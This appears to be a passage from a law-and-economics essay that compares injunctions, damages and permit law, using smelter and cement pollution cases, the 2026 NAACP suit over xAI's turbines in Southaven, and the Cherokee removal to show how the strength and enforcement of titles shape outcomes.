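The companies could capture the sulphur dioxide and turn it into sulphuric acid, although the choice in *Madison* appeared to lie between smoke and closure. In 1907 the two sides were still arguing about whether this could be profitable, and Holmes declined to give the question much weight. By 1916 the Ducktown company had to record how much acid it made each day and what share of the sulphur it recovered. Both companies built acid plants and could then sell acid made from sulphur that had been killing trees, at about three tons of acid per ton of sulphur.

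The acid plant made controlling the smoke much cheaper. If the company can stop the smoke only by closing the works, it loses everything the works earn. With an acid plant, it pays the plant's running costs, minus the income from the acid.

Suppose a smelter earns $100,000 a year and does $5,000 of damage. It will pay the $5,000 rather than close. Now suppose it can stop the smoke with an acid plant that costs $30,000 a year and produces $27,000 worth of acid. The plant's net cost is $3,000, which is less than the damages, so the smelter will build it even if damages are the only legal remedy. If the acid sells for $31,000, the smelter will build the plant without legal pressure. Pigou similarly thought many factory owners would gain by preventing their smoke.

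Somebody has to discover these figures first, though. A company has little reason to spend heavily on research if it expects to pay $5,000 a year, and much more reason if it expects to close. A court that balances the hardships using today's technology may therefore remove the pressure that would have produced better technology. How far this happened at Ducktown is uncertain. One of the companies had spent its $200,000 on experiments before Georgia won anything, so the acid plants can't be credited entirely to Georgia's suit.

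### Atlantic Cement

New York's judges had long refused to balance hardships. In an earlier case, a pulp mill that had cost more than $1 million polluted a stream running past a farm. The farmer lost only about $100 a year, but he got his injunction.

In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals had to decide whether to apply the same rule to a cement plant near Albany. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant, which employed over 300 people. Seven neighbouring owners complained of dirt, smoke and vibration. The trial judge had found a nuisance and estimated the total permanent damage to their properties at $185,000, or about 0.4% of the investment.

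The old rule would have closed the plant at once, which none of the judges wanted. One option was an injunction that took effect in 18 months unless the company found a way to control the dust. The majority rejected it because the necessary research depended on the whole cement industry, and one company could not hurry it. If the 18 months ran out without a solution, a court would find it hard to close this one plant. In the meantime, the threat of closure would press the company to buy off its neighbours. The majority also thought that air pollution in general was a problem for government, and that a court could not solve it in a private lawsuit.

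The majority chose an injunction that would lapse once the company paid permanent damages for all past and future loss. In exchange, the company would get a *servitude*, a lasting right over the neighbours' land, so neither the neighbours nor later buyers could claim again. The majority expected the risk of such payments to encourage cement companies to look for better dust controls.

Judge Jasen, dissenting, accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong". He argued that the company could now harm its neighbours for a fee and, once it had paid, would have no reason to stop. The state may take private land for public use if it pays for it, but he thought this plant served only private profit. *Judicially Licensed Pollution*, a law review comment, likewise treats the ruling as the condemnation of private property for private use. Jasen added that the dust endangered public health and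 that the company had known about its neighbours when it chose the site. He would have given the company 18 months to end the nuisance before an injunction took effect.

His point about incentives applies especially to permanent damages. If farmers can sue again after each bad season, a smelter that cuts its smoke will owe them less. Once Atlantic Cement had paid for future harm, cutting its pollution would save it no money on these seven properties. The majority's answer is more convincing for companies that have not yet paid.

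The case went back to the trial court, the New York Supreme Court. Its decision, *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1972), records that the company had by then spent $1.6 million on switching from coal to oil, adding water sprays and installing a better dust collector. This was more than eight times the earlier estimate of the neighbours' damage, so their claims alone probably do not explain the spending. The neighbours testified that conditions were no better. This evidence does not test Jasen's prediction, because the company made the changes before it had paid for the servitude.

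Four of the seven cases settled in 1970. The remaining owners asked for a "contract price", meaning what a company would have to pay if it needed the servitude and the owner did not want to sell. Oscar Boomer wanted $350,000 for about eight acres with a used car parts business. He said his two young sons hoped to go into the business, and the younger, who was 11, had a long time to work before retiring at 65.

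Judge Dunne thought the contract price was too speculative, but he did not confine himself to market value. Boomer and another owner settled before he published his decision, which left the Kinleys, who had a dairy farm of about 283 acres. He found that the nuisance had reduced the farm's value from $265,000 to $125,000, and he awarded them $175,000. This was $35,000 more than the loss in market value and less than a fifth of the $970,000 they had asked for. The Kinleys kept their title, but he described the land as in a condition of "serfdom or bondage".

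### Why damages deter a richer injurer less

Three amounts help to explain these results:

- *G* is what the injurer gains by carrying on, compared with its best harmless alternative.
- *D* is the damages a court will award.
- *P* is the lowest price at which the owner would agree to the harm.

Under a liability rule, the injurer carries on whenever *G* is greater than *D*. Under a property rule, it can carry on only if *G* is greater than *P* and the two sides agree.

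*D* depends on what the victim loses. If new machinery makes a smelter ten times as profitable, *G* rises but *D* does not, because the farm is worth no more than before. The farmer has the same title and right to damages, but these are now less likely to stop the smoke.

A property rule also stops fewer activities as *G* rises, because the injurer can afford more owners' prices. But an owner can ask for a share of the larger gain, and one who won't sell at any price keeps his land clean however much the smelter stands to gain.

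More accurate damages would hardly have affected whether the Ducktown companies kept operating. Even if Judge Neil had awarded the plaintiffs a thousand times the value of their farms, the companies would have lost less by paying than by closing. Only a large number of other claims could have made closing less expensive than paying.

Most polluters can also choose how much harm to do. Suppose a smelter has room for four furnaces next to a farm worth $100. The first furnace destroys $10 of the farm's value, the second another $20, the third $30 and the fourth $40. The smelter pays for all the damage it causes and runs the number of furnaces that leaves it with the most money.

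| Gain from each furnace | Furnaces it runs | Damages it pays | What is left of the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 1 | $10 | $90 |
| $25 | 2 | $30 | $70 |
| $35 | 3 | $60 | $40 |
| $45 | 4 | $100 | $0 |

The law is the same in every row. At $15 a furnace, the farm loses a tenth of its value. At $45, the smelter destroys the farm, pays the full $100 and still makes $80.

The smelter can also destroy the farm just by growing. Suppose it has room for ten furnaces, each earning only $25. The first four destroy everything the farm has to lose, so the other six add nothing to the damages. With ten furnaces, the smelter earns $250 and pays $100 in damages, leaving $150, compared with $20 if it ran only two. The injurer never owes more than the victim's property is worth, so once damages reach that amount, they no longer discourage expansion.

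An economist could fairly say that nothing has gone wrong if the $100 makes up for losing the farm and nobody else suffers, since the smelter gains more than the farm is worth. But the farmer may value his home at more than its market price, and a hired hand who works there has no title and gets nothing. Smoke can also fall on people who never sue. The majority in *Boomer* acknowledged that the dust might have other consequences, and left those to public health agencies.

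### The case for damages

If seven neighbours can close a $45 million plant, the company might pay them almost as much as it would lose by closing. If it would lose the whole investment, and the two sides settled halfway between that and the neighbours' $185,000 loss, the price would be about $22.6 million. The company would also need all seven to agree, and whoever signed last could demand the most.

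At the retrial, the three remaining sets of owners asked for a more modest total of $1.47 million. That was about eight times the original estimate for all seven, but around 3% of the company's investment. They might well have asked for more if they had still been able to shut the plant.

Injunctions also put other people at risk. The miners and shopkeepers of Ducktown would have had no say in talks between the companies and the farmers, and they could have lost their homes if those talks had failed. Judge Neil assumed that an injunction would force the companies to close. The companies could easily have paid these few farmers many times what their land was worth, but the smoke harmed many other people. Each generous payment would have encouraged the next farmer to sue, and the companies would have needed a deal with every one of them.

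Polinsky partly supports using damages in this situation. He finds that they work better than injunctions when many parties bargain strategically and moving money between them is costly, provided that the court is well informed.

Judge Dunne had good reason to doubt his information about the Kinley farm. One of the company's experts thought the nuisance had reduced the farm's value by $24,750, and another said $35,000. The Kinleys' expert put the loss at $395,500 using the method that gave his lowest figure. The expert who said $35,000 agreed that ten appraisers would probably come up with ten different values. If the estimate is too low, the company will pay too little and do too much damage, and the landowner can't refuse the money and insist on clean air instead.

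### Smelters in the Salt Lake Valley

Some courts refused to balance the two sides' losses. In Utah, James Godfrey and 408 other farmers sued the American Smelting and Refining Company and other smelter owners near Salt Lake City. Sulphur dioxide was ruining their crops, and arsenic in the dust was killing horses and cows. The smelters argued, as the Ducktown companies had, that an injunction would do far more harm than the smoke and seriously damage the state's mining industry. The trial judge granted the injunction anyway in 1906, and a federal appeals court upheld it the following year.

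The appeals judges held that once the farmers had proved a serious nuisance, the usefulness of the smelters was no defence. They read *Madison* as resting largely on Tennessee's 1901 statute, and said that apart from the statute, most precedents were against it. They also doubted that damages could be adequate. A fruit tree might be worth more to its owner than to anybody else, and the smelters' fumes mixed, so nobody could tell how much each smelter owed. The large number of victims, usually an argument for damages, helped persuade these judges to grant an injunction, because without one the farmers would have had to keep bringing separate suits.

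The farmers did have a stronger case on the facts. They owned more than 9,000 acres of fertile, well-settled land, and the judges doubted that the balance favoured the smelters. The judges might therefore not have closed a $2 million business to protect $1,000 worth of thin mountain soil. But they quoted with approval a Pennsylvania ruling that it makes no difference if the victim's property is insignificant compared with the injurer's profits.

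The injunction stopped short of closing the smelters, but it prohibited them from releasing arsenic and from discharging sulphur gas by roasting or smelting sulphide ores with more than 10% sulphur. The companies hoped that filters would catch the arsenic, but admitted that they could reduce the sulphur dioxide only by smelting less sulphide ore. The farmers' rights therefore limited production, and the smelters could not remove that limit just by paying damages.

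## Gas turbines in Memphis: an AI company and its poorer neighbours

The farmers of the Salt Lake Valley had to prove that the smelters were ruining their crops. Today, an American who lives near a large new source of pollution can sometimes win by proving that its owner never got a permit, which is simpler. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, lets ordinary people sue over a missing permit. Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, and neighbouring Southaven, Mississippi, are relying on that right in a dispute with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over the gas turbines that power its data centres.

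### From 35 turbines to 69

Memphis's chamber of commerce announced xAI's first data centre there, Colossus 1, in June 2024. The company put it in an industrial park in the south of the city, near factories and a gas-fired power station. It ran gas turbines there without applying for a permit, under a 364-day exemption, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, said there were as many as 35 turbines. xAI later applied to the county health department for a permit to run 15.

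In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that the charity represents, gave notice that it would sue. The company later removed 20 turbines and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

For its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put most of the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the Southaven site in July 2025. On 25 July an xAI vice-president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the plan. The department replied four days later that the turbines needed no air permit. It understood that they would be "mobile" and "temporary", since each would stay on a flatbed trailer.

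Three turbines arrived on 1 August. There were 18 by the end of October and 27 by early January. The number had reached 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and 69 by the end of July.

Mississippi's exemption covers mobile generators that run for less than a year. The NAACP argues that xAI's preparations did not look temporary. The company laid concrete pads, gas lines and electrical lines, and put up exhaust stacks at least three storeys high.

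In March 2026 the state also gave xAI a permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven. Hundreds of people had attended public hearings, all of them opposed, according to HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026). A spokesperson for the department said the draft permit met every legal and technical requirement. The NAACP (2026) complained that officials had refused to move a hearing held on Election Day, nearly three hours from the people affected.

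### Emissions and neighbours

The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, along with carbon monoxide, fine particles and formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The NAACP estimated what the first 27 turbines could emit. In July 2026, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* separately estimated emissions from 30 of the Southaven turbines, using the manufacturers' figures and assuming the turbines ran all year at 80% of capacity. By October, the NAACP's estimate for the enlarged plant was much higher, IBTimes UK reported.

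| Estimate of potential emissions, in tons a year | Nitrogen oxides | Carbon monoxide | Formaldehyde | Fine particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP, 27 turbines | 1,700 | 580 | 19 | 180 |
| Reuters, 30 turbines | nearly 2,500 | 4,000 | 22 | not given |
| NAACP, enlarged plant | over 5,000 | not given | over 47 | over 400 |

The two estimates for carbon monoxide differ by a factor of about seven for a similar number of turbines, so they depend heavily on assumptions about the machines and their pollution controls. But even the lowest figure for nitrogen oxides is far above 250 tons a year, the level at which the NAACP says a new plant needs a federal construction permit (Reuters cites a threshold of 100 tons). An air quality researcher told Reuters that about half the turbines would put the plant on a par with the 25 American gas plants that emit the most nitrogen oxides.

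These figures describe what the turbines could emit, and nobody has measured how much the neighbours have inhaled. Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (2026) reports that xAI said in the summer of 2026 that its data "shows that local air quality continues to meet or exceed" the standards of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The NAACP says that monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, have recorded ozone above the federal limit for several years. DeSoto County still officially meets federal air standards. Both counties had high ozone before the Southaven turbines arrived, so the readings can't show how much the turbines added.

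The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, a law firm that represents the NAACP. Reuters found that within five miles of the plant, about 46% of residents on the Mississippi side are Black, compared with 33% in the whole county. On the Tennessee side, the figures are 94% and 52%. The Tennessee residents have no say in Mississippi's permits.

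Reuters also found that 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles had higher estimated asthma rates than their counties as a whole. This suggests the neighbours are more vulnerable to dirty air, but it doesn't show that the turbines have made anyone ill. The state department and the EPA did not answer Reuters's questions about the effects on communities of colour, and xAI did not respond.

These comparisons concern race and illness rather than income, and the neighbours are not all poor. One NAACP member is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night. Another is a retired man with three acres. But none of the neighbours could outbid xAI. Ervin Laws, a Southaven resident in his twenties, told Reuters that the noise wakes him at night and he can do nothing about it because Musk has "got more money than me".

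Simple arithmetic supports him. If 10,000 neighbours each found $10,000 to pay xAI to switch off the turbines, they would have $100 million, or 0.5% of the $20 billion the company plans to invest in Southaven. Paying for a few months' delay would cost less than replacing the whole investment, but many households, like the neighbours with $40 in the budget example, would still not have the money.

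### A claim the neighbours need not buy

Congress changed that position by prohibiting anyone from building a major source of pollution without a permit, so the neighbours don't have to pay xAI to get one. Before granting a permit, the state must invite public comment, and the company must use modelling to show that the plant will not push pollution above federal limits. The company must also fit the *best available control technology*, which means whatever reduces emissions as far as the permitting authority considers achievable, taking cost into account.

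This last requirement could have made a difference at Southaven. The NAACP says that of the first 27 turbines, the 14 smaller ones had selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, while the 13 larger ones had only water injection. Permit law requires a company to fit the available controls before it starts, whether or not they are profitable, whereas farmers at Ducktown had to wait for somebody to show that capturing sulphur could be profitable.

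But permit law does not give anyone a right to clean air. A neighbour can't sell xAI permission to run without a permit, and once the state grants one, he can't refuse the pollution it allows. He also depends on the state to decide that the law applies, and Mississippi decided it didn't. The EPA said in January 2026 that even temporary turbines need permits if they emit enough, but it later told Reuters it was considering more flexible rules for portable units.

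Congress anticipated that regulators might not act, so the Act's *citizen suit* provision lets anyone sue a company that builds a major source without the required permit. For most other violations, the plaintiff must give 60 days' notice, and can't sue if the EPA or the state is already diligently pursuing the polluter in court. The judge can order the company to comply and can impose a penalty of up to $124,426 for each day of violation.

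The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. It asked the court to rule that the companies had broken the law, stop the turbines until they had permits and pollution controls, and impose daily penalties. In June the Department of Justice tried to have the case dismissed. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* argued that restricting the turbines could threaten national security because xAI's systems support American military operations, including those involving Iran. Mississippi's governor supported the intervention.

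Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on 19 October but refused to dismiss it. According to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026), she wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the Act.

On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. The company had argued that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that citizen suits are unconstitutional. She disagreed on all three points, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). A turbine on a trailer is not a mobile source if it doesn't move while running. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued. Setty (2026) reports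 in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* that on 30 November the government was asking for permission to appeal against the refusal to dismiss.

Mississippi's regulators kept their position after the October rulings. The department said that it was not a party to the case and that the order was "not binding upon the agency", according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the state's Permit Board upheld its permit for the 41 permanent turbines in November, after a two-day hearing.

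### What changed xAI's behaviour

The citizen suit seems most likely to have had an effect, but the evidence is mixed. IBTimes Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* notes that xAI removed the extra turbines at Colossus 1 only after the NAACP's notice. But before the notice, the company had applied for permits for only 15 turbines, so it may have planned to remove the others anyway.

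At Southaven, the number of temporary turbines rose from 27 to 69 in the months after the NAACP sued. On 30 July 2026 xAI announced an agreement with the state to remove all 69, starting in August and finishing by July 2027. The permanent plant is due to replace them. The lawsuit may well have helped bring about this agreement, since the state had shown little sign of wanting the turbines gone. But xAI would have needed them less anyway once the permanent plant was running. The state later gave the company another five months to run some of the temporary turbines because the permanent ones were late.

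Delay therefore benefits xAI. If it keeps to the agreement, it will have run temporary turbines at Southaven for nearly two years, and may have finished with them before any court orders it to stop. A court could still impose penalties later, but at one violation a day they would total at most about $45 million for a full year, or roughly 0.2% of the planned investment. Reuters says that getting a federal permit could have taken years. A company that expects to earn more than $45 million from starting a year early has a reason to start and pay, as the Ducktown smelters did.

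If Judge Brown balances the hardships when she decides on an injunction, as Judge Neil did at Ducktown, she will have to weigh the neighbours' health against a very large investment and the government's claims about national security. But the NAACP can argue, as Isaac Farner could not, that Congress has already prohibited running a plant like this without a permit.

xAI had to reduce the number of turbines at Colossus 1 to what its permit allowed, and the 41 permanent turbines at Southaven will have to keep to the limits in their permit. But the state exempted the temporary turbines from needing a permit, and those are the ones the neighbours have been living with.

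The neighbours have also tried a nuisance-style claim. In June 2026 three DeSoto County residents filed a class action over the noise, which they say has affected more than 10,000 people, disturbed their sleep and lowered the value of their homes. WBHP's *Mississippi Residents Sue SpaceX, xAI Over Power Plant Noise* (2026) and WCBI's *Class action lawsuit filed over xAI facility noise in Southaven* (2026) both describe the suit. The plaintiffs want damages and quieter turbines, but do not ask xAI to leave. Sturges made a similar complaint on Wimpole Street, though about a single neighbour with two mortars. It isn't clear that the suit has changed anything yet.

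xAI has also made promises to Memphis. In 2025 it was spending $35 million on an electricity substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant to support the city's utility, and it pointed to hundreds of jobs and millions of dollars in local taxes. These may be real benefits, but they don't clean the air, and a family near the turbines gets no more from the substation than a family on the other side of the city. The neighbours didn't negotiate them in exchange for accepting the turbines either. In Cheshire, the power company at least paid the people who lived under the plume.

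State regulators have been stricter about water. In August 2026 the department notified MZX Tech that the company had started construction on about 30 acres at Southaven without the required permits, and said it would seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. xAI told investors the total might reach $6.1 million. The state was willing to penalise the company when it agreed that the company had broken the rules.

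### Why pollution lands on poorer people

Reuters quotes a specialist who says the news agency's findings fit a wider pattern in which communities of colour face more pollution from fossil fuels. Such a pattern could arise in at least four ways, and there is some evidence from Memphis on each.

Companies may simply be looking for cheap, suitable land. Colossus 1 is in an industrial park. The Southaven site was a long-dormant power plant, according to an NBC News story reposted as Drudge Retort's *Axios*, which makes it an obvious place to generate electricity. If poorer people already live near old industry, new industry will be built near them too, even if nobody targeted them.

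Making companies pay for the harm wouldn't necessarily remove this incentive. Suppose noise from a plant reduces the value of each of the 1,000 houses nearby by 10%. The company owes $40 million if the houses are worth $400,000 each, but $15 million for the same noise if they are worth $150,000 each. A company that pays full damages for lost property value therefore has a reason to build near cheaper houses.

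Alternatively, a company may prefer places where opponents can't do much. After its fight in Memphis, xAI put its next turbines in a state whose regulator told it within four days that it needed no permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center says xAI officials planned on "copying and pasting" their earlier approach. But the site is about a mile from the data centre, so convenience may explain the choice just as well. Hundreds of residents turned out in opposition and lost, which suggests that a neighbourhood can be easy to override even when it is well organised.

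Pollution can also change who lives in a place. Suppose a house sells for $200,000, but a similar one near a noisy plant sells for $150,000. A family that can borrow only $160,000 has to take the noise. Richer families can pay to avoid it, so over the years the area becomes poorer, even if it was rich when the company chose the site. People who already owned homes there lose as well. Eddie Gossett, who is 76 and lives down the road from the turbines, told NBC News that he had intended to die there and now "couldn't give my house away". He still has title to the house, but that doesn't help him leave. A tenant can move out without losing $50,000, but if the plant closes, her landlord may raise the rent.

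This sorting can't explain who lived around the Southaven plant when the turbines arrived, because people had not had time to move. It might help explain the older pattern of housing and industry around the plant, but families do not always choose freely where to live. In a 2022 *Nature Energy* study cited by Reuters, researchers from UCLA and Columbia University found that *redlined* neighbourhoods, where banks had discriminated against Black mortgage applicants, now have disproportionately high exposure to pollution from fossil fuel facilities. We can't tell from that association alone whether companies built where residents had little influence, or whether families who couldn't get a mortgage were unable to move away.

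Finally, regulators may enforce the law less strictly in poor or Black areas. Mississippi's exemption for the turbines looks like weak enforcement, and Judge Brown's reading of the law supports that view. But to show that enforcement was unequal, we would need to know how the state treats similar turbines near richer or whiter neighbourhoods. It may be just as lenient with any company that offers a $20 billion investment. Poorer neighbours would still be worse off if companies tend to build such projects near them, and they would have to rely on a group like the NAACP to sue for them.

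## Cherokee land: a recognised title without enforcement

The Ducktown basin, where copper was later smelted, belonged to the Cherokee Nation until the 1830s, as did much of northern Georgia and parts of Alabama and North Carolina. In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States guaranteed the Cherokees all the land they had not given up. Under the treaty, any American who settled on that land lost the protection of the United States, and the Cherokees could punish him as they liked. Federal law also banned private purchases of Native land and let the president send soldiers to remove intruders.

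On paper, a property rule protected Cherokee land, because the United States could get it only with Cherokee consent. The Cherokees sold large areas in treaties up to 1819 and then stopped selling. In 1823 their council told federal negotiators that it would never give up another foot of land.

But the federal government had also promised Georgia in 1802 that it would buy out Native titles inside the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. In return, Georgia gave up its claims to what became Alabama and Mississippi. Georgia's politicians came to see the Cherokees' refusal to sell as a broken federal promise.

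### One permitted buyer

Chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations sold land to private companies in 1773 and 1775. People claiming under those sales later sued a man whose title came from the federal government, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823). Chief Justice John Marshall called the Native nations "the rightful occupants of the soil", with a legal claim to keep it and use it as they chose, but held that they could not sell it to whomever they pleased. He reasoned that European discovery had given the discovering government the sole right to buy the land from its inhabitants, and that the United States had inherited that right from Britain. Stuart Banner's *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) describes the change in Native rights as one "from ownership to occupancy".

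The ruling meant that the government could buy land for less. Suppose a tract is worth $60 to a Native nation and $100 to settlers. If two land companies want it, they will bid against each other until the price is close to $100. If the government is the only permitted buyer, it can offer $61 because the nation has nobody else to sell to. Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that the colonies and later the United States kept this rule because it prevented their own people from bidding up the price. The rule also had a more respectable purpose, which was to stop private buyers from persuading a few individuals to sell land that belonged to a whole nation.

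### Settlers and game

Settlers often reduced the value of Native land before anyone tried to buy it. As Kades describes, they cleared the forest where game lived, hunted heavily, often only for skins, and let loose cattle and hogs that competed with wild animals for food. In 1801 William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, estimated that one white hunter destroyed more game than five Native hunters. The next year the Shawnees complained that settlers would be angry if a Shawnee killed one of their cows or hogs, yet the settlers were killing the little game the Shawnees had left.

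Much of this harm was incidental. A settler who clears a field to plant corn may never think about the deer hunters across the boundary. But the harm helped the government buy land cheaply. Kades compares it to smoke from a factory whose owner would pay up to $200,000 for a neighbouring farm. The farmer wants at least $100,000, but he may settle for $50,000 if the smoke stunts his crops. He would have no reason to lower his price if he could claim full damages for the nuisance, but Native nations had no such remedy against neighbouring settlements.

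The government knew about this effect and relied on it. In 1783 George Washington wrote that Native people would retreat as settlements advanced and would be "as ready to sell, as we are to buy". He thought this was the cheapest way of dealing with them. In 1796, as president, he told the Cherokees that game was growing scarce in their woods. So a loss that a settler caused by accident could still be part of the policy of the officials who encouraged him to move there.

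By the 1820s many Cherokees lived mainly by farming, so the disappearance of game harmed them less. The intruders they faced wanted the land itself. After prospectors found gold in Cherokee territory in the late 1820s, thousands of miners moved in without permission. This was expropriation, although at first no government had ordered it.

The federal government often struggled to control people like these. The Hoover Institution notes that frontier settlements usually came before forts and that settlers refused to comply with federal policy. In 1830 federal soldiers drove some of the miners out of Cherokee territory, but President Andrew Jackson withdrew the soldiers later that year at the request of Georgia's governor.

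### A win in court

Georgia passed laws that extended its authority over Cherokee territory from June 1830 and declared Cherokee law void. The state also barred Cherokees from testifying in most cases involving white people, so a Cherokee farmer whose white neighbour took his cattle could not give evidence. In *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, Banner distinguishes the right to govern land from the right to own it, as Carson (2006) points out in a review. Once Georgia had taken over the right to govern, individual Cherokees found it very hard to defend their ownership.

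Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in May 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. The Act let the president offer Native nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the east. It did not authorise him to force anyone to go, and it expressly left existing treaties in place. But a nation that refused would remain on its land under state laws that Jackson did not intend to resist.

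The Cherokees took their case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which held in 1831 that it could not hear the case because they were not a foreign state. The following year the Court decided *Worcester v. Georgia*, which raised the same issue in a case it could hear. Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, was serving four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokees without a state licence. Chief Justice Marshall ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, because the treaties left relations with the Cherokees to the federal government.

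Georgia had not sent a lawyer to argue the case, and it ignored the judgment. Worcester stayed in prison until January 1833, when he accepted a pardon. Jackson wrote to a friend that the decision was stillborn, since the Court could not make Georgia obey. The Court had adjourned for the year, and the procedure for enforcing its judgments against a defiant state was unclear. Nobody had ordered Jackson to do anything, but he showed no sign of wanting to help.

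The state then surveyed the Cherokees' land and gave it away to white Georgians by lottery. John Ross, the Cherokees' principal chief, came home from a trip to Washington in 1835 to find a lottery winner's family living in his house.

By then some prominent Cherokees had concluded that their nation would lose the land whatever it did. They included Major Ridge, his son John and the newspaper editor Elias Boudinot, all of whom had earlier opposed removal. In December 1835 Major Ridge, Boudinot and a few others signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all Cherokee land in the east for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. John Ridge, who was in Washington at the time, added his name the following March. None of them had authority from the Cherokee government. Ross had asked for $20 million earlier in 1835, perhaps to gain time. He sent the Senate a protest with more than 15,000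 names, out of a population of roughly 16,000, though critics questioned some of the names. The Senate ratified the treaty by 31 votes to 15, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. The ban on private purchases may have protected Native nations from private deals with unauthorised sellers, but it did not stop the government from making such a deal itself.

The treaty gave the Cherokees until May 1838 to leave, but only about 2,000 did. General Winfield Scott then arrived with about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen, who took families from their homes and held them in camps. Most of them travelled west that autumn and winter, and the last groups arrived in 1839. Historians often estimate that about 4,000 people died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards, though the number is disputed.

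It matters whether the government chose to remove the Cherokees or could not hold back the settlers, because better policing would solve only the second problem. Guive's *The case for AI property rights*, which draws on this history to ask whether AI systems would expropriate people, attributes the loss of Cherokee land to both racist ideology and a lack of police to keep whites out. The shortage of police was real, but it explains only part of what happened. The miners came without permission, whereas Georgia's legislature passed the laws and ran the lottery, and the federal government negotiated the treaty and sent the troops. A government that could find 7,000 men to remove the Cherokees could presumably have spared some to keep intruders out. However, guarding a long boundary for decades would have cost far more than one summer's operation and might have meant fighting Georgia.

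Seventy-five years after *Worcester*, the Supreme Court protected Georgia from the Ducktown smelters, partly because the state had given up the use of force when it joined the Union. The Cherokees had also placed themselves under the protection of the United States by treaty, but the Court had ruled that they could not sue in their own name.

### Why buy land you could take?

By 1830 the United States was much stronger than any Native nation, yet it still paid for land. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) explain this by comparing fighting with bargaining, and Kades builds on their argument. War destroys lives and property, so if both sides expect the same result from a war, they can avoid those losses by agreeing on something close to that result.

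In the earlier example, a tract is worth $60 to a Native nation and $100 to settlers. If a war over it would cost each side $10 and each has an even chance of winning, the settlers can expect $40 from fighting (half of $100, minus $10). They would therefore pay up to $60 for the land, which would also leave them with $40. The nation can expect $20 from fighting (half of $60, minus $10), so it would accept any price above that. Both sides would prefer a sale at, say, $40 to a war.

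| Settlers' position | Most they will pay | Least the nation will accept |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot take the land by force | $100 | $60 |
| They have a 50% chance of winning a war | $60 | $20 |
| They have a 90% chance of winning a war | $20 | $0 |

In every row, the settlers buy the land and nobody fights. The nation can insist on being paid what the land is worth to it only in the first row. When the settlers are almost sure to win a war, the nation would rather give up the land for nothing than fight.

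A threat works only if the stronger side would carry it out. If a war would cost the settlers $95, even a 90% chance of winning would leave them worse off than staying at home. The nation can then ignore the threat and ask for at least $60. Being able to inflict heavy losses can therefore protect a title almost as well as a court.

Poor information can lead to war. If each side believes it has a 90% chance of winning, the settlers will pay at most $20 but the nation now wants at least $44, so they can't agree. Kades finds that one or two defeats were usually enough to convince the nations of a region that further resistance would lose them more than it gained. The Americans also invited chiefs to see their cities and weapons, which taught the same lesson without a battle.

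A standing army changes who pays for a war. Before there was one, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or call on a local militia. Suppose that federal taxpayers now cover $8 of the settlers' $10 cost. With a 90% chance of winning, the settlers will pay at most $12 for the land instead of $20. The two sides can still make a deal if they agree about the odds, but a smaller disagreement can now prevent one. A nation that puts its own chances at 40% will want at least $14, which the settlers would have paid before but will now refuse. In a passage quoted by Consortium News, Anderson and McChesney add that professional soldiers may gain from a war even when the population loses.

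Bargaining is also harder when ownership is unclear. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that eastern nations mostly farmed and had clear land rights that their neighbours recognised. Plains nations followed the bison herds and could less easily mark or enforce a boundary. Some nations also had no leader who could hold his own warriors to an agreement.

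The Cherokees had farms, known boundaries and, from 1827, a written constitution. According to the model, they should have been among the easiest nations for the United States to negotiate with. Their government could give a binding answer, but it refused to cede the land.

### Treaties and battles

To test the model, Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties in the next three decades. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the army. According to the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation opposed to standing armies, they estimate that the army raised for the Mexican War of the 1840s led to almost 12 more battles a year, and the build-up around the Civil War to about 25 more. These estimates account for changes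 in population and newly settled land.

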